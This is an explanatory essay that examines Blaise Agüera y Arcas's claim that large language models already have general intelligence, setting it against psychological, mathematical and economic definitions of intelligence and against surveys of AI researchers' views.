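# Do large language models already have general intelligence? What researchers believed in 2025, and the argument from intelligence tests

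## What exactly is claimed, and who claims it?

Large language models (LLMs) are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write essays and computer programs, answer exam questions and hold conversations. Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to general intelligence, meaning competence across many kinds of mental task, including unfamiliar ones. In November 2025, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued in the *Nature* essay "What is the future of intelligence?" that LLMs are already intelligent. He wrote that people are running out of tests that they pass and machines fail, and that intelligence is a matter of computation, which a machine can carry out as well as a brain. He acknowledged that other researchers disagree. He had made an earlier version of the case in 2023 with the computer scientist Peter Norvig, and the psychologist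 Gary Marcus replied sharply to it in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence).

### How a language model works

A language model assigns probabilities to the ways a text might continue. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ₋₁, the model computes a probability P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris".

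During training, the network predicts each token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and a program compares each prediction with the token that came next. The penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the network gave that token, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty. The network picks up whatever regularities help it predict, and nobody programs in rules of grammar or facts about the world. Developers usually train the network further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it.

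To write, the software draws a token from the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so each token shapes what follows. The context window is the text the network can take in at one time, and in the largest models it now holds roughly the length of *The Lord of the Rings*. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, Agüera y Arcas described feeding tokens back into the network as a substitute for recurrence, in which a network's earlier state feeds back into itself. Recurrence is common in brains, but most LLMs lack it.

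Nearly all current LLMs use the transformer, a network design Google researchers published in 2017. It processes all the tokens of a training passage in parallel, so developers can train it on very large texts with very many chips. This made scaling possible, which means improving a model by using more computation, data and parameters without changing the basic method. Agüera y Arcas told Poggio Lab that the transformer contains no magic ingredient, and that other kinds of network would behave in much the same way if they were large enough, though some would waste more computation. He cited no experiment for this judgement, but it matters to his case because, if the design isn't special, size is the obvious candidate for what enabled a text predictor to explain a joke.

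### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning in the *Nature* essay goes like this:

1. Few tests remain that people pass reliably and LLMs fail.
2. Intelligence is essentially computational. It consists in carrying out certain computations, whatever the material that carries them out. Agüera y Arcas calls this the view of most computational neuroscientists, the researchers who study how brains process information.
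3. A working "simulation" of intelligence is therefore intelligence, in the way that a simulated addition is an addition.
4. Scaling has produced such a simulation, so LLMs are intelligent.

In *What is Intelligence?*, published a few weeks before the essay, Agüera y Arcas (2025) gives a fuller illustration than the addition example. He asks the reader to imagine an artificial kidney made of carbon nanotubes that does everything a kidney does. A patient who needed a transplant would not care what it was made of. He likewise thinks of intelligence as something a system does, and he distrusts any claim that a system that appears intelligent on every available test is not really intelligent.

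Neither the claim about tests nor the claim about computation is enough alone to show that LLMs are intelligent. If intelligence is computation, some machine could be intelligent, but a pocket calculator also computes and nobody thinks it is a mind. If LLMs pass the tests that people pass, that shows only that they perform well on those tests, and a critic can accept this while calling the performance an imitation. Agüera y Arcas combines the claims to answer both objections. He still has to assume that passing the tests is good evidence of the right computation, rather than a different one that gets the same scores.

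This assumption is harder to justify than it looks. Agüera y Arcas calls two functions equivalent if they give indistinguishable outputs for the same inputs. That definition covers every possible input, but a set of tests samples only a few. He also says that the outputs of LLMs and people are distinguishable. Speaking to Poggio Lab, he called LLMs "jagged", remarkably good at some things that people do poorly and remarkably bad at some things that most people do well, and he compared the two profiles to a pair of keys whose teeth do not line up. So he must mean that an LLM computes a different function from a human mind, but one good enough and broad enough to be called intelligent as well.

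The word "few" in the claim about tests is a concession. The book says that the best models do not match the median person on every test, and that they can fail at logic, reasoning and planning tasks that most people would find easy. It lists Mathematical Olympiad problems and Bongard problems (visual puzzles that require finding the rule that separates two sets of drawings) as still at the frontier of what models can do. By December 2025, however, he was telling Julien Crockett (2025), in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, that models from Google and OpenAI had done very well at the Olympiads. The closing of that one gap lends some support to his view that the remaining gaps are temporary, but it is not evidence of how many there are.

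The word "reliably" also matters, because people fail tests too. Agüera y Arcas complains that critics treat one silly answer from an LLM as proof of incapacity, though they would never judge a person that way. He told Crockett that he once shared a stage in Seattle with Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher who had said that LLMs lack common sense. He asked her three or four of the questions that supposedly showed this, and she got one wrong. The anecdote shows that a fair version of the claim about tests would compare the error rates of people and models over many problems under the same conditions, though it proves nothing about LLMs.

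The claim also depends on what "intelligent" means. Agüera y Arcas defines intelligence by what a system does to predict and influence its surroundings, and he accepts that every living thing therefore has it, including bacteria and mushrooms. A sceptic could agree that LLMs are intelligent in this sense and concede almost nothing. But he also makes the stronger claim that LLMs have general intelligence. He told Poggio Lab that he finds it "extremely confusing" when colleagues deny this, given how many things the models do better than he does. The argument from intelligence tests concerns only this stronger claim, since bacteria meet the broad definition without being able to take a test.

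He means the claim about computation literally. In September 2025 he told an audience that brains are computers, rather than merely resembling them, and called this the premise of computational neuroscience, according to Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025). Noema's *AI Is Evolving*, which he wrote with James Manyika, extends the claim to the rest of nature, where they say computing went on long before anyone built a machine to do it.

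### The author and his change of mind

Agüera y Arcas studied physics and has a background in computational neuroscience, according to *Is AI intelligent?*, Goodall's review of his book. He joined Google in 2013 after working at Microsoft, and he now leads a Google research group, Paradigms of Intelligence, that looks to biology for new approaches to computing. Among engineers he is best known for federated learning, which trains a shared model on many people's devices without collecting their data in one place. The Transmitter's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* credits him with inventing it. He has therefore worked on both subjects that the argument joins. He also works for a company that sells LLMs and stands to gain if the public thinks of them as intelligent, which is a reason to check his premises rather than rely on his authority, but not a reason to think they are false.

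He did not always believe this. Around 2015, his team at Google was building the software that suggests the next word on Android phone keyboards, and he saw no chance that a bigger version of it would learn to reason. In a passage Crockett quotes from the book, he compares that hope to reaching the moon by climbing a tall enough tree. He writes that most AI researchers expected real intelligence to require an extra component in the code, although they could not agree on what it was.

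Two Google chatbots changed his mind, first Meena and then its successor LaMDA, which he stayed up late using on many nights in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's public release. Both were weak by present standards, but by his account to Poggio Lab they could write a short working function, analyse a short poem, or tell a joke and explain why it was funny. They could also apply a new term that a user had defined in the middle of a conversation. He had thought such abilities were far beyond what neural networks then did, which was mostly sorting images into categories. Once he saw weak versions of them, he concluded that more scale and some adjustment would supply the rest. Goodall quotes him as saying "the nerds were right", meaning the people who had insisted that bigger was better and whose approach he had looked down on.

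I think most readers would say his change of mind should carry some weight, because he had expected the opposite and had professional reasons to.

The evidence is thin, though. It consists of his memory of informal conversations, and he says the tasks were absent from LaMDA's training data but does not describe how he checked. He is more careful about the Olympiad results. He told Crockett that nobody can be sure the solutions were not in the training data, and the same doubt applies to a short poem or a joke.

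Agüera y Arcas acknowledges that few of his colleagues agree with him. His book opens by saying that "few mainstream authors claim that AI is 'real' intelligence", and he adds that he does. He later divides reactions to LLMs into acceptance and denial, and says that most researchers are still in the denial camp. He also told Poggio Lab that his is not the majority view. These are his impressions, and he gives no count, but they are easier to believe because they go against his interest in the argument.

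In *Nature* he appeals to most computational neuroscientists for the premise that intelligence is computation. In the interview, however, he says that surprisingly many people, "even in computational neuroscience", deny that LLMs have general intelligence. Both statements can be true, because a neuroscientist may think that the brain is a computer and that an LLM runs the wrong computations, or too few of them. But then agreement on the premise doesn't support the conclusion that LLMs have general intelligence, and his argument depends mostly on the claim about tests.

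He thinks the resistance is partly psychological. In his experience, ordinary people readily call LLMs intelligent, and he suspects that experts hold back because they have more invested in being exceptionally clever themselves. That may be true of some experts, and a critic could reply by pointing to Google's financial interest, but neither motive bears on whether the models are intelligent.

### Three questions that get run together

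Arguments about AGI often shift between three questions: whether today's models have general intelligence, whether scaling present methods will produce it, and when machines will do most human work. Present performance is evidence about the first. The second depends on how performance grows with size and whether some abilities need a different design. The third depends on all of this and on other factors such as cost, regulation, robotics and how quickly firms reorganise.

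The economist Noah Smith writes in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, published in his newsletter Noahpinion, that AGI "is certainly here" but that the world looks much as it did. Employment has suffered no significant disruption, and long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did a decade ago. He does not expect even mathematicians to lose their jobs en masse, although AI has begun to solve open problems in their field. These claims conflict only if the definition of AGI includes automating work, as OpenAI's does. The company's charter, quoted in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By that definition, Smith's evidence would show that AGI has not arrived.

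Agüera y Arcas credits scale with having produced general intelligence, but he also told Poggio Lab that merely growing transformers will not solve every remaining problem, such as memory. Some developers hoped that a long enough context window would serve as long-term memory, and he thinks it is now clear that it does not. When the window is very full, a model starts to perform poorly if a user changes direction or tells it to stop doing something, because old instructions stay in the window and the model fails to separate them from those that still apply. AI agents work around this by writing notes to files and reading them back. Someone who counts long-term memory as part of general intelligence could accept all of these observations and conclude that LLMs are not yet generally intelligent.

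His more recent writing makes the terms even less clear. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, say that AGI "may arrive" through societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any single model, implying that it has not arrived yet. The simplest reading is that "AGI" in 2026 means something larger than the general intelligence he had already attributed to a single LLM, though he may have changed his mind in the ten months after the *Nature* essay or deferred to his co-authors' wording.

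## What do researchers mean by general intelligence?

Whether an LLM has general intelligence depends a good deal on the definition. Psychologists start from how people's test scores vary. Some AI researchers have borrowed psychologists' methods, while others have built new definitions from mathematics or economics. A model can meet one definition and fall far short of another, and several definitions have no pass mark.

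### The general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. In his data, classics and French correlated at 0.83, and mathematics and music at 0.51. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in almost every collection of mental tests they have tried, and they call it the positive manifold.

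Spearman attributed the pattern to a single general factor, g. Factor analysis, the statistical technique for extracting such a factor, gives each test a "loading", so that multiplying two tests' loadings gives roughly the correlation between them. In Spearman's data, the loadings are 0.96 for classics and 0.65 for music, and their product, 0.62, is close to the observed correlation of 0.63. The loadings for his six measures reproduce all fifteen correlations among them to within about 0.06.

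An IQ score is, roughly, an estimate of where someone stands on g compared with other people. In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) say that g accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in intelligence test scores, and that it predicts school results, job performance, income and lifespan.

This record is a good reason to take g seriously, but it doesn't show that people have a single general ability. Godfrey Thomson raised this objection in 1916. Suppose the mind contains three unrelated processes, A, B and C. One test draws on A and B, another on B and C, and a third on C and A. If each score is the sum of two processes that vary equally, any two tests correlate at 0.5 because they share one process. Factor analysis then finds a general factor that accounts for half the variation in each test, even though no process contributes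 to all three.

Conway and colleagues defend a modern version, process overlap theory. They argue that answering a test item requires several processes. Some are specific to verbal or spatial material, while others control attention and so are used in many tests. No single process is necessary for every item, so they conclude that "there is no general ability". On this view, g results from test performance, much as a student's grade average summarises the marks without causing them.

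The correlations alone can't show which explanation is right, since simulations have shown that either can produce the positive manifold. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that tests that each measure only one attribute could in principle distinguish the two, because the correlations between them should disappear if overlap is the whole explanation. But it adds that such tests appear impossible to make.

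Even if g is a real ability, researchers can't measure it by testing one person or one model alone, because it describes how the members of a population differ from one another. Those who want to use psychology to judge a single machine have mostly turned to the longer list of more specific abilities below g.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities

Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, split intelligence into fluid ability, which people use to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised ability, which is what they have learned. His student John Horn added further abilities. John Carroll then reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and arranged the abilities in three layers, with g at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow ones such as associative memory at the bottom. Psychologists now call the combined model the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC)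 theory, and the designers of most major IQ tests follow it.

The list of broad abilities has never been quite fixed. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a version with 16, including smell and touch. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* gives about eight, with more than 80 narrow abilities below them, and splits what used to be one long-term memory ability into learning and retrieval.

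McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts how the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the joint name in 1999, mainly so that teams working on two overlapping test batteries could talk to each other. The three psychologists disagreed about what the list meant. Horn thought g was a statistical abstraction with no basis in the brain. Carroll thought it might well have a biological basis, though he conceded that it could be "merely a mathematical artifact". Cattell preferred several general capacities to one. McGrew knew both Horn and Carroll and says the joint name exasperated them. He now recommends the plural, "CHC theories".

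The CHC list gives AI researchers who adopt it a well-tested catalogue of how people's abilities vary, but not an agreed account of what intelligence is. Conway and colleagues say that CHC is an excellent model of how test scores correlate but isn't a psychological theory.

### A formula for any agent

IQ tests compare people with other people, which is no help with a machine that might be far better or far worse than any person. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a single scale for people, dogs, robots and programs. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and distilled them into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they wrote it as a formula:

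Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
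- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) weights each environment by its complexity, halving the weight for every extra bit. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They argue that IQ tests already rely on this principle. For example, when a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and then 58.

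Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one of 2 bits and a more complex one of 3 bits, which the formula weights at 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one has a total of 0.225 + 0.025 = 0.25. A more even agent that scores 0.6 and 0.8 has a total of 0.15 + 0.1, which is also 0.25. The measure rates the two as equally intelligent, even though the first does poorly in one of the two environments. Breadth counts because good results in more environments raise the total, but an agent gets no extra credit for performing evenly across them.

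Specialized systems still score badly. Legg and Hutter discuss Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at championship level. Chess is a fairly complex environment, so it has a small weight, and Deep Blue would earn almost no reward in any other. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost every environment. A drawback of this weighting is that the tasks on which people usually judge LLMs, such as a conversation in English or a week's work in a law office, would contribute almost nothing to the total, because describing them would take a very long program.

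Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because that would require knowing the shortest program that describes each environment. To be sure a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those never finish running, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which. A longer search can turn up shorter programs, but nobody can be sure of having found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore describe the measure as only "asymptotically computable" and offer an approximation for practical testing.

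The choice of reference computer is another difficulty. Switching computers changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable choice. But K is in an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an economic analysis, supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection has some merit, because even if it is wise for an agent to try simple explanations first, it doesn't follow that success in simple worlds should count for more.

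### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC puzzles, disagrees with Legg and Hutter that intelligence can be measured on one absolute scale. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he also argues that most AI tests mistakenly measure skill, which he considers only a product of intelligence. Developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a known task by programming in knowledge of it or supplying unlimited training data, and neither requires the system to handle anything new.

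Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. To measure it, a tester has to account for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after fifty practice games and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, even though they would play equally well in a tournament.

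LLMs get less credit for their skills under this definition because their training data includes so much of what people have written. Passing a law exam means little unless we know how much law, and how many similar exams, the model has already read. But some of their behaviour does count in their favour. Agüera y Arcas recalls LaMDA picking up a term that a user had defined a few lines earlier, which is closer to what Chollet wants to measure than passing any exam.

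Chollet does not think people have unlimited general intelligence either. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and jump well, so a statistician could extract a general factor for fitness, but even the fittest athlete could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, and they can solve puzzles about packing shapes in two dimensions but are practically helpless in four. They are good at finding the shortest route that visits every city on a small map, but when looking for the longest route they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining city. He concludes that general intelligence "is not a binary property" but a spectrum, and that it makes sense only relative to some range of tasks. For AI, he thinks that range should be the tasks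 that matter to people.

The claim that general intelligence doesn't exist even in people can therefore mean two different things. Conway and colleagues deny that one ability lies behind all test results. Chollet accepts that human abilities reach well beyond the problems people evolved to handle, but denies that they extend to most conceivable tasks. Neither denies that an ordinary person is competent at many kinds of mental task, including unfamiliar ones, which is all "general intelligence" needs to mean here. Still, if they are right, people may have only a collection of separate skills, so it is a weak objection to LLMs that they do too. It is still a good objection that LLMs lack some of the skills people have.

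### Levels of performance and generality

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed levels of general intelligence modelled on those that engineers use for self-driving cars. Their grid combines performance, which is how well a system does compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it does that well. They judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it, and do not require it to have a body.

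At the lowest level above no AI at all, "Emerging", a system does about as well as an unskilled person. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the levels above it. A "Competent" system must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general form. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is a narrow Virtuoso. In the version of the scale that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, the general levels cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

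This scheme classes ChatGPT and Gemini as "Emerging AGI". METR's *AGI*, a briefing by an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that they were capable in many domains but remained below the median skilled person in most of them. The label is generous in including the term "AGI", but the standard for the next level, "Competent", is strict because it compares models with skilled adults, and most people are not skilled at most things. Someone of average education asked to translate Finnish, debug a database and draft a contract would also fall short of it.

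The grid's main weakness is the word "most", because a system's level depends on which tasks the assessor lists. A list of office work done in text would favor an LLM. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have also objected that the scheme allows only "narrow" and "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they propose five grades of generality instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, accepts that existing tests miss part of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. It suggests a taxonomy of mental abilities to fill the gap.

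### Ten abilities and a percentage

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, had already tried something similar with the CHC list. They count a system as AGI if it at least matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental abilities. The 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, McGrew, a leading CHC scholar, and Marcus, a persistent critic of LLMs.

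They left out the physical and sensory abilities that a computer program has no use for, and chose ten abilities worth 10 points each. Each ability is divided into narrower ones with their own tasks, many adapted from tests for people. A system counts as AGI only if it scores 100 per cent by solving every task. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
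|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Half of culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction; all of adapting to an unstated rule |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | All of sound; most of vision; half of combining the senses |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | All of avoiding made-up answers; some fluency |
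| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | All of visual reasoning and scanning; part of the rest |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm and musical judgement; part of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

The zero for long-term memory storage is the most striking result. The tasks include recalling the plot of a film the user showed the model last weekend, or applying a format they had agreed on earlier in the week. Neither model could do this, because neither carried new knowledge from one conversation to the next. Developers work around the problem with long context windows and search tools, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions" that create an illusion of generality. This seems a little harsh, since people also keep diaries and look things up, though people also get better at a job by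 doing it, which is harder to replace with notes.

A single percentage hides much of this. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should count as generally intelligent, however well it scores on other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

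The equal weights are also a choice, as they acknowledge, and so is the way they divide the list. They count memory storage and memory retrieval as separate abilities, which gives long-term memory a fifth of the marks. The older CHC list treats the two as one. If they had done the same and weighted the nine remaining abilities equally, GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to 61 per cent. Sight and hearing affect the score more. Visual processing, auditory processing and the parts of working memory that use images or sound make up 28 points, of which GPT-5 earned 12. On the other 72 it earned 45, or about 63 per cent, which is still far from full marks. A blind or deaf adult can have general intelligence, so it isn't clear why a machine should need abilities such as keeping a beat to have it.

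Most adults may also be unable to get full marks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered every tested area, which is more than having a university degree. The tasks range from calculus and art history to musical judgement. A fair comparison with "a well-educated adult" would require the scores of actual well-educated adults, and their median might be some way below 100.

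Finally, two graders could reach different totals, because the definition specifies tasks with examples and people grade the answers by hand. The paper that proposed the definition presents the lack of a fixed question set as a strength, because developers can't train a model on the questions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) agrees that fixing the ten areas in advance stops a system from passing on a favourable selection of areas. It also points out that the definition never says whether a model may have help from a prompt, and that covering ten areas is not the same as coping with novelty, which is what Chollet cares about most.

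The GPT-5 figures date from October 2025, when their authors thought a perfect score unlikely within a year. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) cites 58 per cent instead of 57, a difference too small to matter. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still takes its frontier scores from the original authors' table, but those scores are for a 2025 model and should not be used to judge the models of late 2026.

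### The economic definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines general intelligence without reference to psychology, as the ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work. The system must also be "highly autonomous", so a model that drafts excellent reports but needs an employee to set up and check every step would not qualify. The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, or whether physical work counts. METR used a more exact definition for its own briefing, which requires AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects lasting months.

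Other versions use money directly. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly considered a threshold of $100 billion in profits, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has suggested economic growth of 10 per cent. Such thresholds are easy to check. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. They prefer to treat an AI that makes human labour obsolete as a separate idea. A machine with every ability of a well-educated adult might also earn very little if it cost more to run than an adult costs to hire, or if the law kept it out of most professions.

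The charter's wording is better than this because it concerns what systems can do, not what they earn. Employment figures are only indirect evidence of whether a system meets the charter's standard, since firms may be slow to adopt a system that could already do the work. But the standard can shift. If machines took over bookkeeping and its price collapsed, bookkeeping would become a smaller share of economically valuable work, and the test would depend more on the work people still did better.

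### GPT-5 under each definition

GPT-5, as it stood in October 2025, is a good test case because Hendrycks and colleagues described its abilities in detail. Some frameworks have no official rating for the model, so several of the results below are judgements based on that description.

| Definition | Does GPT-5 have general intelligence? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| General factor g | No answer | g describes differences within a population |
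| Legg and Hutter | A degree | Nobody can compute the score, and there is no threshold |
| Chollet | A degree | It learned from vast amounts of data, and it scored nothing for adapting to an unstated rule |
| Morris and colleagues | Yes at "Emerging", probably no at "Competent" | It is broad, but weak in several areas compared with skilled adults |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, 57 per cent of the way | It lacks lasting memory and much of visual reasoning |
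| OpenAI's charter | No | It can't build up experience in a job, so most work still needs a person |
| Agüera y Arcas's broad definition | Yes | It predicts and influences its surroundings, as bacteria do |

The entry for Morris and colleagues is the least certain. METR rated the chatbots before GPT-5 as "Emerging", and GPT-5 was clearly better at mathematics and reasoning. It might have reached "Competent" on a list of mostly text-based tasks, but it would not have if the list included tasks that need sight or memory across several weeks.

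Language models count as generally intelligent only under the two undemanding definitions. Bacteria meet one of them, and the other requires a system to match unskilled people. Agüera y Arcas doesn't have to accept a definition that requires expert work or a perfect score on ten abilities, so this doesn't make the *Nature* essay wrong. But unless he names a threshold, "already intelligent" is a weaker claim than many readers will take it to be.

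The checklist is also relevant to his premise that few tests remain, even if one rejects it as a definition. A month before the essay appeared, Hendrycks and colleagues found that the best models could solve only about half of a large collection of tasks, many of them easy for people.

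## What do surveys of researchers show?

Agüera y Arcas says that few of his colleagues agree with him that LLMs are already intelligent, but he gives no count. The best-known survey asked AI researchers whether scaling would produce AGI, and a smaller one asked whether current LLMs are intelligent. No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers, cognitive scientists, neuroscientists or philosophers whether current LLMs have general intelligence, so anyone who claims to know the majority view is inferring it from answers to other questions.

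### The AAAI survey on scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, published a report on the future of the field. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, chose 24 experienced researchers to lead the work, and the society also surveyed its wider community. The survey received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). About 20 per cent of respondents were students, 67 per cent worked or studied mainly at universities, and 19 per cent belonged to corporate research groups. Just over half were in North America.

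Seventy-six per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, a result that made the news. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as 76 per cent of all 475 respondents, and as a view about LLMs. Replacing "current AI approaches" with LLMs does little harm, because anyone who doubts that all current approaches together would be enough must also doubt that LLMs alone would be.

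The number of people behind the 76 per cent is less certain, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, but only 31 per cent answered those on embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems that act in a physical world. The percentages in the chapter on AI agents fit a total of 167 people, or 35 per cent of respondents. If between 31 and 55 per cent also answered the AGI questions, the 76 per cent amounts to roughly 110 to 200 people, not the 361 that Live Science's wording implies.

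Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) also overstate the standing of the respondents. Their *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, which answers yes, cites the figure as the view of "leading researchers". The figure comes from the survey of the wider community, and a fifth of those respondents were students, though the phrase would fairly describe the 24 panel members. Not everyone who worked on the report was a sceptic. Peter Norvig, who had argued alongside Agüera y Arcas in 2023 that AGI had arrived, contributed to the AGI chapter.

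Someone who thought that AGI already existed could not sensibly answer a question about whether scaling would produce it, so most of the 76 per cent presumably thought it did not exist yet. Many of the other 24 per cent probably thought the same, but may have expected larger models to produce it. The share of respondents who thought AGI did not exist yet is therefore more likely to have been above 76 per cent than below it.

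But this applies only to AGI as each respondent understood it. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* notes that the field has no formal definition of AGI or agreed test for it. A respondent who took AGI to mean a machine that outperforms experts at most jobs could have answered "very unlikely" and still thought that ChatGPT was competent across many kinds of mental task. Nobody asked respondents about that weaker claim, so the 76 per cent can't be counted as rejecting it.

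The panel's reasons for doubt are more informative than the percentage, because they directly concern what current systems lack rather than a prediction about scaling. According to The Decoder's summary, these systems struggle with long-term planning, reasoning about causes and dealing with the physical world. They also cannot learn continuously and have no structured memory of past episodes. The memory problems match the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for storing new knowledge.

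Many respondents also thought that neural networks would need help from an older kind of AI. Symbolic AI works with explicit statements and rules, as a program does when it checks a mathematical proof line by line. AAAI asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8 per cent of those who answered said at least half. Members also doubted, by a large majority, that neural networks alone could match human intelligence, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*

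Only 37.4 per cent of respondents said that a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning, and only 23.7 per cent said that it must use a formal system, so a demand for infallible logic doesn't explain their answers. Most set lower requirements, such as the ability to take in knowledge and explain a conclusion, which an LLM can at least appear to do. It is also unclear which approaches they counted as current and which as new. An LLM that passes a sum to a calculator, or a plan to a program that checks it, already combines a neural network with symbolic software.

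Another chapter of the report, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks chaired, seems to support the same conclusion. About 170 people answered its questions, and 79 per cent of them disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. The statement does not specify whether people overrate or underrate AI. The chapter interprets the answers to mean that people overrate it, which is reasonable because 74 per cent also thought hype was steering AI research. It also warns that people who chose to answer questions about hype may not be typical. Even if respondents think the public expects too much of AI, they could still consider it intelligent.

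### A survey that asked about current models

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) addressed the question more directly in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they collected 303 complete responses from researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the study of how computers handle human language), machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields. They asked whether current LLM-based systems are intelligent and whether future systems based on similar technology would be.

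| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current LLM-based systems are intelligent | 3% | 27% | 40% | 31% |
| Future systems based on similar technology will be | 7% | 33% | 44% | 16% |

About 29 per cent of respondents agreed that current systems are intelligent, and 71 per cent disagreed. The question did not include the word "general", but anything with general intelligence is intelligent. At most about 29 per cent of this sample could therefore have consistently agreed with Agüera y Arcas that LLMs have general intelligence.

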